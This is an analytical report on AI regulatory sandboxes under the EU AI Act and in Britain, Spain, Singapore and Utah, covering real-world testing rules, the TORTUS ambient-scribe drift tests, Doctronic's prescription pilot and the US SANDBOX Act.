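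### Using personal data

Data can be a developer's hardest legal problem. For example, a hospital that scanned patients to treat them cannot simply give the scans to a software company for a different purpose. Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only inside a sandbox and only if the system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as public health, the environment, transport safety or the quality of public services.

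A participant may process personal data only if it needs the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and anonymous or synthetic data would not suffice. The data must stay in a separate, isolated and protected environment that only authorised people can access. The processing must not lead to decisions about the people concerned, and the participant must delete the data when the project or the retention period ends. The authority normally publishes a short summary of the project.

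A program that detects tumours could qualify, but a commercial hiring tool probably could not. Ahern suggests that the conditions may be burdensome enough to put off even eligible providers. The hiring company has another option in Article 4a, which applies inside and outside a sandbox. It permits the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a company may be unable to tell that its software ranks one ethnic group lower than another. The European Union's 2026 amendment built Article 4a from an older provision and extended it to more companies.

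### Testing in real-world conditions

Sooner or later most products need a trial with real users. Article 60 sets the rules for such trials outside a sandbox, and since the 2026 amendment the sandbox plan has to incorporate the real-world testing plan when a supervised project includes one. The main conditions resemble those of a clinical trial:

- The market surveillance authority, which polices products on the market, approves the plan. If it has not answered within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
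- The trial lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of another six.
- The people taking part give informed consent first. Under Article 61, they must learn what the trial is for, how long it will last, that they may refuse or leave at any time without suffering for it, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded.
- Qualified staff oversee the trial, and they must be able to reverse or ignore whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.
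- The provider reports serious incidents and either removes the danger at once or suspends the trial.

Approval by silence is the weakest of these protections, because an overloaded authority would approve plans that nobody had read. Consent can also be weak, because an applicant who badly wants a job may not feel free to refuse, even if the consent form allows it. The employer would do better to select people in the usual way, let the software rank them in parallel and ignore its rankings until the trial is over. As an exception, the police may test without consent where asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on the people concerned and the tester deletes their data afterwards.

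The 2026 amendment widened the range of products that companies can test in this way. Article 60 used to cover systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. It now also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow trials of AI in a further group of products, including cars and aircraft, under national frameworks that they must notify to the Commission before implementing. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, these provisions apply from 2 August 2026. Work on the frameworks has begun, at least for vehicles. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission briefed the AI Board, on which every member state sits, about national frameworks for autonomous vehicles.

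Those frameworks must include most of the conditions in Article 60. The compulsory list omits the condition that people can reverse the system's decisions, according to the marked-up text of the full Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This is probably because a car's decision not to brake can't be reversed. Trials on public roads also expose pedestrians who never consented to take part. Safety drivers, speed limits and restricted routes therefore have to provide the protection that reversibility and consent provide elsewhere, and each national framework has to specify them.

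### The power to suspend

When testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must reduce it. If no effective remedy is possible, the authority can suspend the testing or the provider's participation, temporarily or permanently, under Article 57(11). Ahern reads this to mean that a temporary suspension gives the provider time to work on a remedy, and a permanent one follows if the authority concludes that none is feasible. The authority must report either kind of suspension to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act at EU level.

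A suspension stops the experiment but does not ban the product. The company could leave the sandbox, change its software and take it through the ordinary conformity assessment. It would have trouble doing so quietly, because the authority and the AI Office both know why the test stopped. The authority also keeps all its usual powers to supervise and correct, which matter more than the suspension if the company decides to sell the product unchanged.

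### What a participant gains and does not gain

At the end, the authority gives the provider an exit report that sets out the activities, results and lessons. The provider can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It may use both documents to show that its product complies, but they do not replace the conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take them "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

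| Matter | Position of a participant |
|---|---|
| Guidance | The authority explains what it expects under the rules and helps to identify and reduce risks. |
| Fines under the AI Act | None, if the participant keeps to the plan and the terms, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. |
| Fines under other laws | None, if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on it. Otherwise they remain possible. |
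| Damage to other people | The participant is liable, as it would be outside a sandbox. |
| Relaxation of the rules | No general waiver. Article 59 permits some reuse of personal data. |
| Permission to sell | None. Leaving the sandbox gives no approval and no presumption of conformity. |

A presumption of conformity means that authorities assume a product meets the requirements unless someone shows otherwise. Providers get it by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A sandbox exit report doesn't create this presumption, so a participant still has to show that its system meets the requirements, though it can use the report as supporting evidence.

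The protection from fines may also be weaker than it sounds. Many of the Act's duties concern systems on the market, which a sandbox project has not reached. Ahern thinks the better reading is that the relevant rules still apply in the sandbox, but notes that the Act isn't explicit about this. Even if a participant is protected from fines, an authority could declare that it broke the law, which might help someone suing the company. If a project leaks medical records, the more serious legal risk is under data protection law, where the participant avoids a fine only if the data protection authority was actively involved.

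Claims for damages are the larger risk. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour during a trial, the patient can sue the provider, even after consenting to the trial. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so such claims depend on existing liability laws. Ahern suggests compulsory insurance to compensate third parties, and points to Britain, which took that approach to automated vehicles in 2018. Insurance would protect patients better than the present rules, under which a start-up may owe damages it cannot pay.

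Other developers may never see the exit report. Under Article 57(8) it becomes public only if the provider and the authority both agree, and even the Commission and the AI Board need the provider's agreement to read it. Providers have the most reason to withhold reports of serious failures, which would be the most useful to other developers. The final recitals favour wide publication and suggest a language that many providers understand, but the provider can still refuse. An authority could still tell other regulators about a kind of failure without identifying the product, for example that a bias filter stopped working on translated applications.

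### The EU-level sandbox

The 2026 amendment also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to run its own sandbox, and it sets no start date. The sandbox would cover the two kinds of AI system that the AI Office alone supervises. The first is built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in its corporate group. The second is part of a very large online platform or search engine, or qualifies as one itself.

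Under this division, a chatbot from the company that trained its underlying model would go to the AI Office. A hiring tool that a start-up builds on the same model would stay with a national authority, as would a medical device, regardless of who made its model. The AI Office must give priority to small and medium-sized companies and to somewhat larger ones, called small mid-caps. Few companies of these sizes train their own general-purpose models, so the priority may have little practical effect for systems whose developer also trained the model.

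The EU-level sandbox would also examine AI systems, not the models they are built on. A test of whether a frontier model could help someone break into a power station has no obvious place in it, and the Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. The sandbox therefore adds less to the testing of dangerous capabilities than its name suggests, though the AI Office could still use it to see how a developer's safeguards work in a finished product. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, may set up another sandbox for those institutions' own systems.

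### How far the member states have got

Ahern surveyed public announcements in June 2025, just over a year before the original deadline. Only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were carrying out plans (Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland), and four had declared definite intentions (Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Netherlands). Another sixteen had published no detailed plans. These groups total 26 member states because they omit Greece.

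Experience with financial technology sandboxes seems to have helped countries set up or plan AI sandboxes. By Ahern's lists, eight of the ten countries with an AI sandbox or definite plans for one had already run a financial technology sandbox, compared with eight of the sixteen without plans. The numbers are small, and a government that likes sandboxes will tend to set up both kinds, so that experience may not be the cause.

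By spring 2026 the main obstacle was the lack of common rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing published on 1 April, noted that the Commission had not yet adopted the implementing regulation, four months before the deadline. Some countries in Ahern's largest group have made progress since then. Germany's telecoms and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, for instance, now explains in its own *AI regulatory sandboxes* that a sandbox can be physical, digital or both, and can take physical products as well as software. According to Uuk, member states compared their experience with sandboxes at the AI Board in November.

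The new deadline still leaves companies little time. The Act's main duties for hiring software and similar uses begin to apply on 2 December 2027, four months after the deadline for opening national sandboxes. A company that applied on opening day might wait three months for an answer, which would leave one month for the whole project. Sandboxes that open early will therefore be much more useful for the first high-risk products than those that open on the last permitted day.

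### Too few examiners

Ahern doubts that every member state can staff a sandbox properly. Examiners need to apply knowledge of the technology, product safety and fundamental rights to a single product. Financial sandboxes needed a lot of hands-on supervision, and they helped only the firms they admitted. Spain's pilot took 12 projects from 44 applications. If all 27 member states took 12 each, they would supervise 324 projects at a time, which is not many for the EU market.

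The EU has mostly responded by giving governments more ways to share the work and, through the amendment, an extra year. Governments may set up joint sandboxes with their neighbours, though in June 2025 Ahern found no sign that any planned to. Under the final recitals, an authority with limited capacity can concentrate on a few sectors for a period, send participants to outside test facilities and recover its costs from larger companies.

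None of this supplies the missing specialists. The Act requires member states to give their authorities enough resources, but the European Parliamentary Research Service warns that some authorities will probably get more than others. Fees help only if large companies apply. A joint sandbox looks like the best option for a small country, because three governments can share one examiner who understands medical software instead of competing to hire that person.

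### Shopping for a lenient sandbox

With 27 authorities interpreting one law, the same system could be judged differently in different countries. Ahern adds that the authority running a sandbox might interpret the Act differently from the harmonised standards once these appear. The Czech standards agency is building that country's sandbox, which may reduce the conflict there. Companies could exploit differences between countries by applying wherever the examiners demand least, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". The European Parliamentary Research Service raises the same concern. Governments may have reason to tolerate it, since each hopes to attract AI companies and a reputation for being lenient brings in applicants.

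The EU's main defence is the implementing regulation, which applies common admission criteria to every sandbox under the Act and aims at mutual recognition of results. The final text is stricter than the Commission's December 2025 draft, which would have had authorities "take into account" the AI Board's templates. Under the final recitals, authorities should apply the templates and may adjust them only where a project's needs make this strictly necessary. The Board and the Commission are to evaluate the sandboxes together, possibly through an independent body.

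Using the same forms does not make authorities equally strict. One could accept a bias test on 50 applications while another insists on 5,000. The simplest check would be to compare their exit reports, but the companies can keep these confidential. An independent evaluator with access to the unpublished reports could tell whether one country's authority never finds a problem. The recitals only suggest such an evaluator, and the rules would be stronger if they required one.

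Member states have also agreed on non-binding common principles for all kinds of sandboxes, which the Commission proposed in September as a Council Recommendation. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the Council announced the agreement on 4 December. The Recommendation sets out minimum elements for a shared framework. Under it, governments should keep the administrative burden low, and sandboxes may offer temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Divissenko regards the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

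For AI sandboxes, the binding implementing regulation will matter more than the Recommendation. The Recommendation could be useful where a project needs more than one sandbox. A delivery robot, for example, might need an exemption from traffic rules, which a sandbox under the AI Act has no general power to grant but a national transport sandbox might. The Recommendation could also add to the confusion that Ahern describes, since companies would hear that sandboxes offer exemptions and then find that the AI sandbox mostly doesn't.

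### Why a company might stay away

A sandbox offers free advice, but it takes time and exposes the company to scrutiny. Participants may have to show trade secrets to officials who also deal with their competitors. They may reveal that their product is far from ready, and if the authority suspends a test, it informs the AI Office. Participants get no waiver and no presumption of conformity. A large company can pay for legal advice, follow the harmonised standards when they are available and buy tests from a private laboratory. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence from advisers that such companies may feel confident enough to do without a sandbox.

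Some EU measures make sandboxes more attractive. Small companies enter free of charge, officials have a duty of confidentiality, and a project with a real-world trial now needs only one combined plan. But the amendment that introduced the combined plan also made it easier to stay out. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products can now run real-world trials under Article 60 without joining a sandbox. They still need the market surveillance authority's approval, but they avoid months of supervision.

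A presumption of conformity on exit would be the most attractive incentive. Ahern cites a proposal to link simplified assessments to the exit documents, which would spare companies from proving the same things twice. But a presumption would also make lenient sandboxes a much bigger problem. At present, a company that finds an undemanding authority gets a favourable report and perhaps a faster assessment, but a notified body or a market surveillance authority can still disagree. With a presumption, the least demanding sandbox in the EU could make it easier to sell a product in all 27 countries.

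The EU has so far accepted a less attractive sandbox to keep that second check. Luxembourg is seeking a compromise in which its sandbox would give an assurance of compliance but leave certification to the notified bodies. If Ahern is right about demand, most applicants will be start-ups that cannot afford the alternatives. Authorities would then learn a lot about small companies' products but little about those of the large companies whose systems reach the most people.

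## What national sandboxes waive, supervise and test

Most governments that run an AI sandbox leave the law as it is and offer companies advice, supervision or help with testing, but Utah suspends particular state rules so that an AI system can do work that the law otherwise reserves for licensed people. The schemes also differ in whether a test can hurt anyone. In Britain's sandbox for medical AI, a product's output during a test does not affect any patient's care, while patients in Utah take medicines whose prescriptions an AI system has helped to renew.

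| Scheme | Rules waived | People exposed | Entrants | Length | Power to stop | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's pilot | None | Only users of products already in service | Providers and users of high-risk AI; 12 systems | Set for each call, under a 36-month decree | The authority, or the company by leaving | 16 guides to compliance |
| UK AI Airlock | None | Nobody beyond the product's existing use | Makers of medical AI; 7 products in phase 2 | About six months | The medicines regulator, under its ordinary powers | Programme reports and case studies by the companies |
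| UK financial regulator's AI schemes | No general waiver | Nobody in the Supercharged Sandbox; customers in live testing | Financial firms | Some months for each group | The firm or the regulator | Mostly figures on demand |
| Utah | State rules named in each agreement | Patients and other users | Companies that negotiate an agreement | 12 months for the prescription pilot | Either side, at any time | The agreement, status reports and data summaries |
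| Singapore's pilot | None | Depends on the application | Companies that use generative AI, each with a tester | Some months | The company | Case studies and general lessons |

### Spain's 12 high-risk systems

Spain set up its sandbox before the EU had finished the AI Act. Royal Decree 817/2023 let companies try out the requirements that the Act was about to impose on high-risk systems, and in April 2025 the government chose 12 systems from fields such as biometrics, employment and critical infrastructure. Each company assessed its own product against the requirements, with help from officials and advisers. The sandbox had little to waive because the requirements did not yet apply. Companies stayed liable for any damage.

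The pilot tested the rules as well as the products. If a company with expert help couldn't work out what "human oversight" required of its software, other companies would probably fail too. Officials used the experience to write 16 guides on subjects such as risk management and record-keeping, which Spain's AI supervisory agency published in December 2025. Companies that never entered the sandbox can use them too. Readers can learn much less about what was wrong with the 12 products, such as whether any of them treated women worse than men.

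### The UK's AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock for software that counts as a medical device. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes three kinds of test. In a simulation, regulators, doctors and engineers discuss invented cases. In a virtual test, the company runs the software on prepared data. In a "real-world" test, the software works on real but anonymised data alongside doctors, who do not use its output to make decisions.

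The pilot began in spring 2024 and ended in March 2025. The MHRA took five of 40 applicants, and four finished. Their tests turned up quite different kinds of problem:

- AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers medical questions after first retrieving passages from official clinical guidelines. It invented nothing in 436 answers, against 23 inventions by a model without retrieval. By the same rule of thumb as for Magpie, its true rate could still be about 0.7 percent.
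- Philips had a language model write 4,000 artificial radiology reports, which could stand in for patients' records when testing other software. Using a second language model to judge them raised the worry that it would share the first one's errors and approve them.
- Newton's Tree tried out a system that monitors medical AI in use. It covered 180 reports at two hospitals, and at one of them staff were relying too much on the AI. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and level of experience all contributed.
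- OncoFlow compared ways of explaining an AI system's reasoning to doctors, patients and regulators, who turned out to need different explanations.

The over-reliance is the most informative result, because testing the software alone could not have revealed it. The same program would presumably have been safer in a hospital with less tired staff.

For the second phase, from April 2025 to May 2026, the MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications. Only three went through virtual and real-world tests. The other four were discussed in workshops, so their findings are expert opinions about scenarios, though these can still be useful. Numan, a company that sells weight-loss treatment online, brought an AI health coach that it regards as a wellbeing product. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), workshop participants were comfortable with the coach giving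 general advice on diet and exercise, but not with it explaining a person's own blood results. They also thought that several harmless features could add up to a medical device, which a company could miss if it reviews each update separately.

Another workshop product, DeepX AI, sorts suspicious skin lesions. Its good average performance could hide worse results for people with darker skin, and there is little British data to check this. Participants discussed but did not settle whether data from other countries could fill the gap, or how to improve results for one group without making them worse for another.

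The programme has been better at identifying gaps in the rules than at closing them. In an evaluation of phase 2 that the MHRA commissioned from Woodnewton, a research agency, participants praised the open discussion, but their most common request was for it to produce clearer guidance. Some change is under way. One workshop dealt with plans in which a manufacturer and its assessor agree in advance which updates the manufacturer may make without a new assessment. British law did not formally provide for such plans during the tests. The government has since published draft regulations that would do so for some devices, though it might have done this without the Airlock.

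A further round, on mental health, opened for applications on 23 November 2026. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announces a partnership with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses whether treatments are worth buying, under a programme funded by the Wellcome charity. It cites research in which 37 percent of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Some of those chatbots are probably medical devices and others are not, so Numan's problem will arise again in this round, with more vulnerable users.

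### One product through the Airlock: TORTUS

TORTUS is an "ambient scribe" that listens to a consultation, transcribes it, and uses a language model to write the clinical note. The clinician must review the note before it enters the patient's record. When the company entered phase 2, it had self-certified TORTUS as a Class I device, the lowest risk category, on the grounds that the software only did paperwork. But a language model can add things that nobody said, and if an invented sentence suggests a diagnosis, the software is doing more than paperwork, regardless of how it is classified.

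In the chapter it wrote for the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), TORTUS describes how it measured this "drift". A program split each note into short pieces and compared them with the transcript and anything the clinician had typed in. A language model then checked whether each unsupported piece could lead to a new or changed diagnosis, change a prescription, or affect a clinical decision in some other way. If any piece met one of these criteria, the whole note counted as drifting. In one simulated consultation, the note included the claim that the patient had "no known chemical or asbestos exposure at work", which the transcript did not support. A doctor who believed it might not consider a lung disease caused by the patient's job.

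The company then tested two safeguards it had already built. "The Shell" looks for unsupported statements and removes or corrects them. The "Context Guardrail" blocks typed instructions that ask the model to overstep, such as a request to add a likely diagnosis. The company ran copies of the real consultations through the system with each safeguard switched on or off, without changing the notes clinicians saw.

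| Safeguards switched on | Drifting notes, simulated consultations | Drifting notes, real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

Testing only in simulation would have led the company to overrate the Context Guardrail, one of its two safeguards. The guardrail looked useful there because the company had put a provocative instruction into every consultation, and real clinicians rarely type such instructions. In the real data, the guardrail had no significant effect on the share of text that drifted, which was 2.9 percent without it and 2.8 percent with it. Nearly all the benefit came from the other safeguard, The Shell.

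One drifting note in five is a lot for a finished product, though many of these notes would have harmed nobody. The language model also flagged an invented line advising the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse. The figures do not show how often a clinician would have caught the error on review. The weakest part of the test is the judge, a language model applying questions that the company wrote. The company had hoped that experts at the February workshop would help write the questions and that clinicians would then label notes by hand, but the workshop did not get that far. The MHRA advised on the design and left the testing and analysis to the company. However, the company published the unfavourable 39 percent figure, which suggests it was not trying to flatter itself.

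Soon after the test, on 24 June 2026, an independent assessor certified TORTUS as a Class IIa device, a higher risk category that a company cannot award itself, according to TORTUS (2026). The company's earlier statement of purpose described the software as "purely to support administrative purposes", but the certificate describes it as a clinical decision support tool. The law therefore now treats TORTUS more like the product that the test found. The sandbox probably deserves little credit for this change. The company's announcement does not mention the Airlock, and the assessor reviewed thousands of pages of evidence, which the company is unlikely to have assembled in the few weeks after the test. Both safeguards also predate the sandbox. The company did build a way to test new versions on real consultations without storing patients' data for the Airlock, and it plans to keep using it.

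Its competitors pose the larger hazard. Most ambient scribes in Britain are still self-certified Class I devices, according to the MHRA case study, so no outside body checks how often their notes depart from what was said.

### Finance in Britain, and Singapore's testing market

The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, now has separate schemes for AI experiments and for AI that deals with customers. Its Supercharged Sandbox, which opened in 2025, gives firms computing power, data and tools for early ideas. *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox* (Investment Week, July 2026) reported that the second group of firms would also get access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This is convenient, but a firm that builds its prototype on one developer's model may well stay with it, so the FCA would do well to offer several. AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use a system with real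 customers. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group. The FCA and a technical partner help firms work out how to test and monitor their systems, and ordinary financial regulation still applies.

The FCA's recent figures on its older services mostly measure demand and don't show which hazards the tests found. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Says Two Innovation Services Surpass 2025 Application Total* (2026) reports 194 applications in 2025 to the original sandbox and to a service that advises firms on which rules apply to them, up from 130 the year before. AI featured in 37 percent of the most recent applications.

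In Singapore the regulator plays a smaller role. The AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to promote AI testing, ran the 2025 pilot that paired organisations with specialist testers. Each pair chose its own tests for an application that the organisation was already using or about to use. General benchmarks were of little help because the errors that matter differ between applications. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a summary omits an allergy. Suitable test data seldom existed, so the pairs had to create them. Testers also learned to check an application's intermediate steps, since a wrong final answer often did not reveal where the error began.

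A specialist can find faults like the chatbot's Mandarin-only data leak when the test fits the product. But nobody in the pilot was responsible for acting on a bad result. The tester could tell the company about the leak, and the company could still launch, subject to whatever law already applied. Singapore has since made the pilot a permanent scheme, which will probably improve the supply of good testers but is not a substitute for an authority that can stop a product.

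### Doctronic in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates "regulatory mitigation" agreements with individual companies. An agreement can include reduced fines, time to fix a violation before penalties apply, compensation for users, and other terms suited to the product (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for schools to offer teenagers and software that helps diagnose dental conditions. The state also hopes to learn which laws it needs (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*).

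The best-known agreement, of 6 January 2026, is with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. A patient who already takes a blood pressure medicine, for example, can ask the system for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company limits the service to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says that 125,000 Americans die avoidably each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals might prevent some of those deaths, though people also skip medicines because of side effects or because they feel well.

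State and federal laws do not technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, as Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) points out. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic remains subject to every federal law, so the pilot depends on the FDA choosing not to intervene, and the agency could change its mind.

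In exchange for the waiver, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and it may not sell their data, even in anonymous form. Every month it must report how many requests the system accepted and refused, how many of those a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. Anyone who suffers harm can sue as usual. The agreement lasts 12 months, but either the office or the company can end it at any time for any reason, and the company then immediately loses the waiver's protection. The office has more power here than the EU's authorities, which can suspend a test only over a significant risk that nobody can reduce.

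Incident reporting is a weak point. Doctronic must report harm to a patient's health "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a bad reaction to a renewed medicine will probably go to a hospital, and the hospital has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The state could find such cases by checking the hospital or insurance records of patients in the pilot who consent.

The pilot has three phases, with less human review as it proceeds. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, the pilot was still in phase 1, where a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had submitted its analysis of the cases in which the system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate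 risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits kept the system from dispensing controlled drugs. These findings are reassuring about honest patients, but less so about someone who lies to the system to get a medicine for another person.

The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. By then, the main change was to data collection, as the office and the company had agreed to measure safety first and economic and health outcomes later.

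The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot on 20 April 2026, complaining in a letter to the office that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* that the letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day.

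Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require, as a safeguard, access to the patient's health record from an ordinary, in-person provider. It weighed the advantages against the often incomplete information that clinicians across the country normally have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because a doctor with an incomplete record may remember the patient or telephone the clinic. An AI system that relies on the patient's own account will miss a kidney disease diagnosis that another doctor made last month unless the patient mentions it.

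The pilot continued, and in October Utah added three more, for first prescriptions of acne treatments, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, because no doctor has yet decided that the medicine suits the patient. The new pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans with no human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which is an improvement on a pilot in which the company analysed its own system's disagreements with doctors. Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed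 on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

### The SANDBOX Act

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, and it appears not to have become law. The bill would let a company apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify a federal agency's rule that impeded an AI product. The application would describe the product's benefits, its risks to health, safety and consumers, and the company's plan for reducing those risks. OSTP would pass it to the agency responsible for the rule, which would normally have 90 days to decide. If the agency did not answer, OSTP would assume that it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP, which could overrule the agency.

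A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in all. Companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. Based on the tests, OSTP would also recommend to Congress which rules to change or repeal permanently.

Cruz argues that rules written before AI block useful products, and that the United States will lose ground to China if companies have to wait for agencies to rewrite them. A temporary waiver would show what happens without a rule before Congress decides its future. Cruz also stresses that companies would still have to obey every law OSTP had not waived.

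The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, does not accept that the bill creates a sandbox. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner published there in September 2026, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's terms largely support that description. Waivers could last ten years, longer than almost any AI product stays on the market, so a company could launch, sell and retire a product without ever meeting the waived rule. An agency too overworked to answer a request would approve the waiver by default. In the EU, an authority's silence can also approve a real-world trial, but the rules stay in force during the trial.

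The appeal is the most serious problem. If a company wanted to skip a test that the Food and Drug Administration requires of heart monitors, the final decision would belong to an office whose job is to promote science and technology, even though the people who know what the test catches work at the agency. Utah's medical board was in much the same position when it learned about Doctronic too late to influence the agreement. Defenders of the bill can argue that somebody has to be able to overrule agencies because they tend to protect their own rules. That is reasonable for rules about paperwork, but for rules that protect people from injury, the bill would be easier to defend if the agency had a veto, waivers ended after two years, and an agency's failure to respond counted as a refusal.

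### What has to replace a waived rule

A rule that requires a doctor's signature protects patients in several ways. The doctor may notice that two medicines clash, may refuse a request that looks like abuse, and may lose their licence for being careless. A waiver removes all these protections at once, so the test's own safeguards have to replace them. In Doctronic's case, the ban on controlled drugs deals with the worst forms of abuse, and access to health records would help to catch medicines that clash. The closest equivalent to losing a licence is the office's power to end the agreement. Patients can still sue, but this compensates them after the harm rather than preventing it.

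An authority should write down what each waived rule protects against and which safeguard replaces it, so that no protection is overlooked. It should also decide how much evidence it needs before it reduces human review. If doctors agreed with the AI on 300 renewals in a row, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1 percent, or 1,000 in every 100,000 renewals.

Sandboxes that offer only advice avoid this problem, and their application numbers suggest that companies have reason to join even without a waiver. The second phase of the Airlock had more than seven applicants for each place, and Spain's pilot had nearly four. But these schemes attract few large companies, which made up 8 percent of the Airlock's applicants, compared with 76 percent for micro and small businesses. A waiver might attract more large companies, since they cannot buy one from a law firm, but it would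 lower protection for the products that reach the most people.

An advice-only sandbox cannot show how patients behave when no doctor is involved, for example whether they stop mentioning side effects. But much of the evidence can come first from a test like the one TORTUS ran, in which the AI works on real cases and its output changes nothing. Phase 1 in Utah is close to this, because a licensed practitioner still authorises every renewal and the pilot hardly needs a waiver yet. The state could have delayed the waiver until the system had passed that phase.

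## How tests inside a sandbox produce evidence a regulator can use

TORTUS wrote the questions, ran the tests and analysed the results of its own trial in the Airlock. A regulator cannot tell from such results alone which version of the software was tested, whether the company left out an awkward test, or whether anyone edited a result afterwards. Comparing two companies is harder still, because each will probably have used its own tools and format.

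The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator is free software that addresses these problems for the EU's sandboxes. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) and the University of Luxembourg developed it. Luxembourg AI Factory, a publicly funded programme that helps companies adopt AI, released it on 10 June 2026 (University of Luxembourg, *New open-source tool accelerates testing for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, 2026). *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and a first pilot. The software assembles the technical environment in which testers work, while the competent authority remains responsible for supervision.

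### From a description to a test plan

An assessment begins with a description of the system, because the description determines which tests are relevant. The company that sells software for ranking job applicants would fill in a questionnaire about the software's purpose, its sector and the people it affects. A language model then turns the answers into a "system card", a standard profile that other programs can read. During development, the model sometimes put a system in the wrong sector or described the affected groups too vaguely, and the team has not measured how often this happens. If the card left out applicants with disabilities, testers might not think to check how the software ranks them. Users can correct the card, and an authority would be wise to require a named person to do so.

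In their earlier paper on sandbox procedure, Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls from tests. Controls are the company's own procedures and safeguards, such as a rule that a recruiter reviews each ranking, and the authority inspects them mainly through documents. Tests measure what the system does, and technical experts run them. Buscemi and colleagues illustrate testing with an invented camera system that warns of dangerous behaviour at road junctions. The experts derive three aims from the law's general requirements: the system should cope with varied input, not discriminate, and produce clear decisions. They match each aim to a type of test, each type to a published method, and each method to particular data, software and measurements. The company goes through three rounds of testing in six months, improving the system as it goes, and a large simulation follows in the eighth month.

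The plan also needs thresholds. Suppose the hiring company and the authority have agreed to stop if women rank an average of five places below equally qualified men. They must also decide how many pairs of applications to test. If the gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 places, and the average gap in the test is 3 places, the 95 percent confidence interval for *n* pairs is 3 ± 1.96 × 20/√*n*. With 100 pairs it runs from about −1 to 7, so the true gap could easily exceed the limit. With 400 pairs it runs from about 1 to just under 5. The plan should therefore require the upper end of the interval, not just the measured average, to stay below five. Otherwise a company could improve its chances of passing by running a small test.

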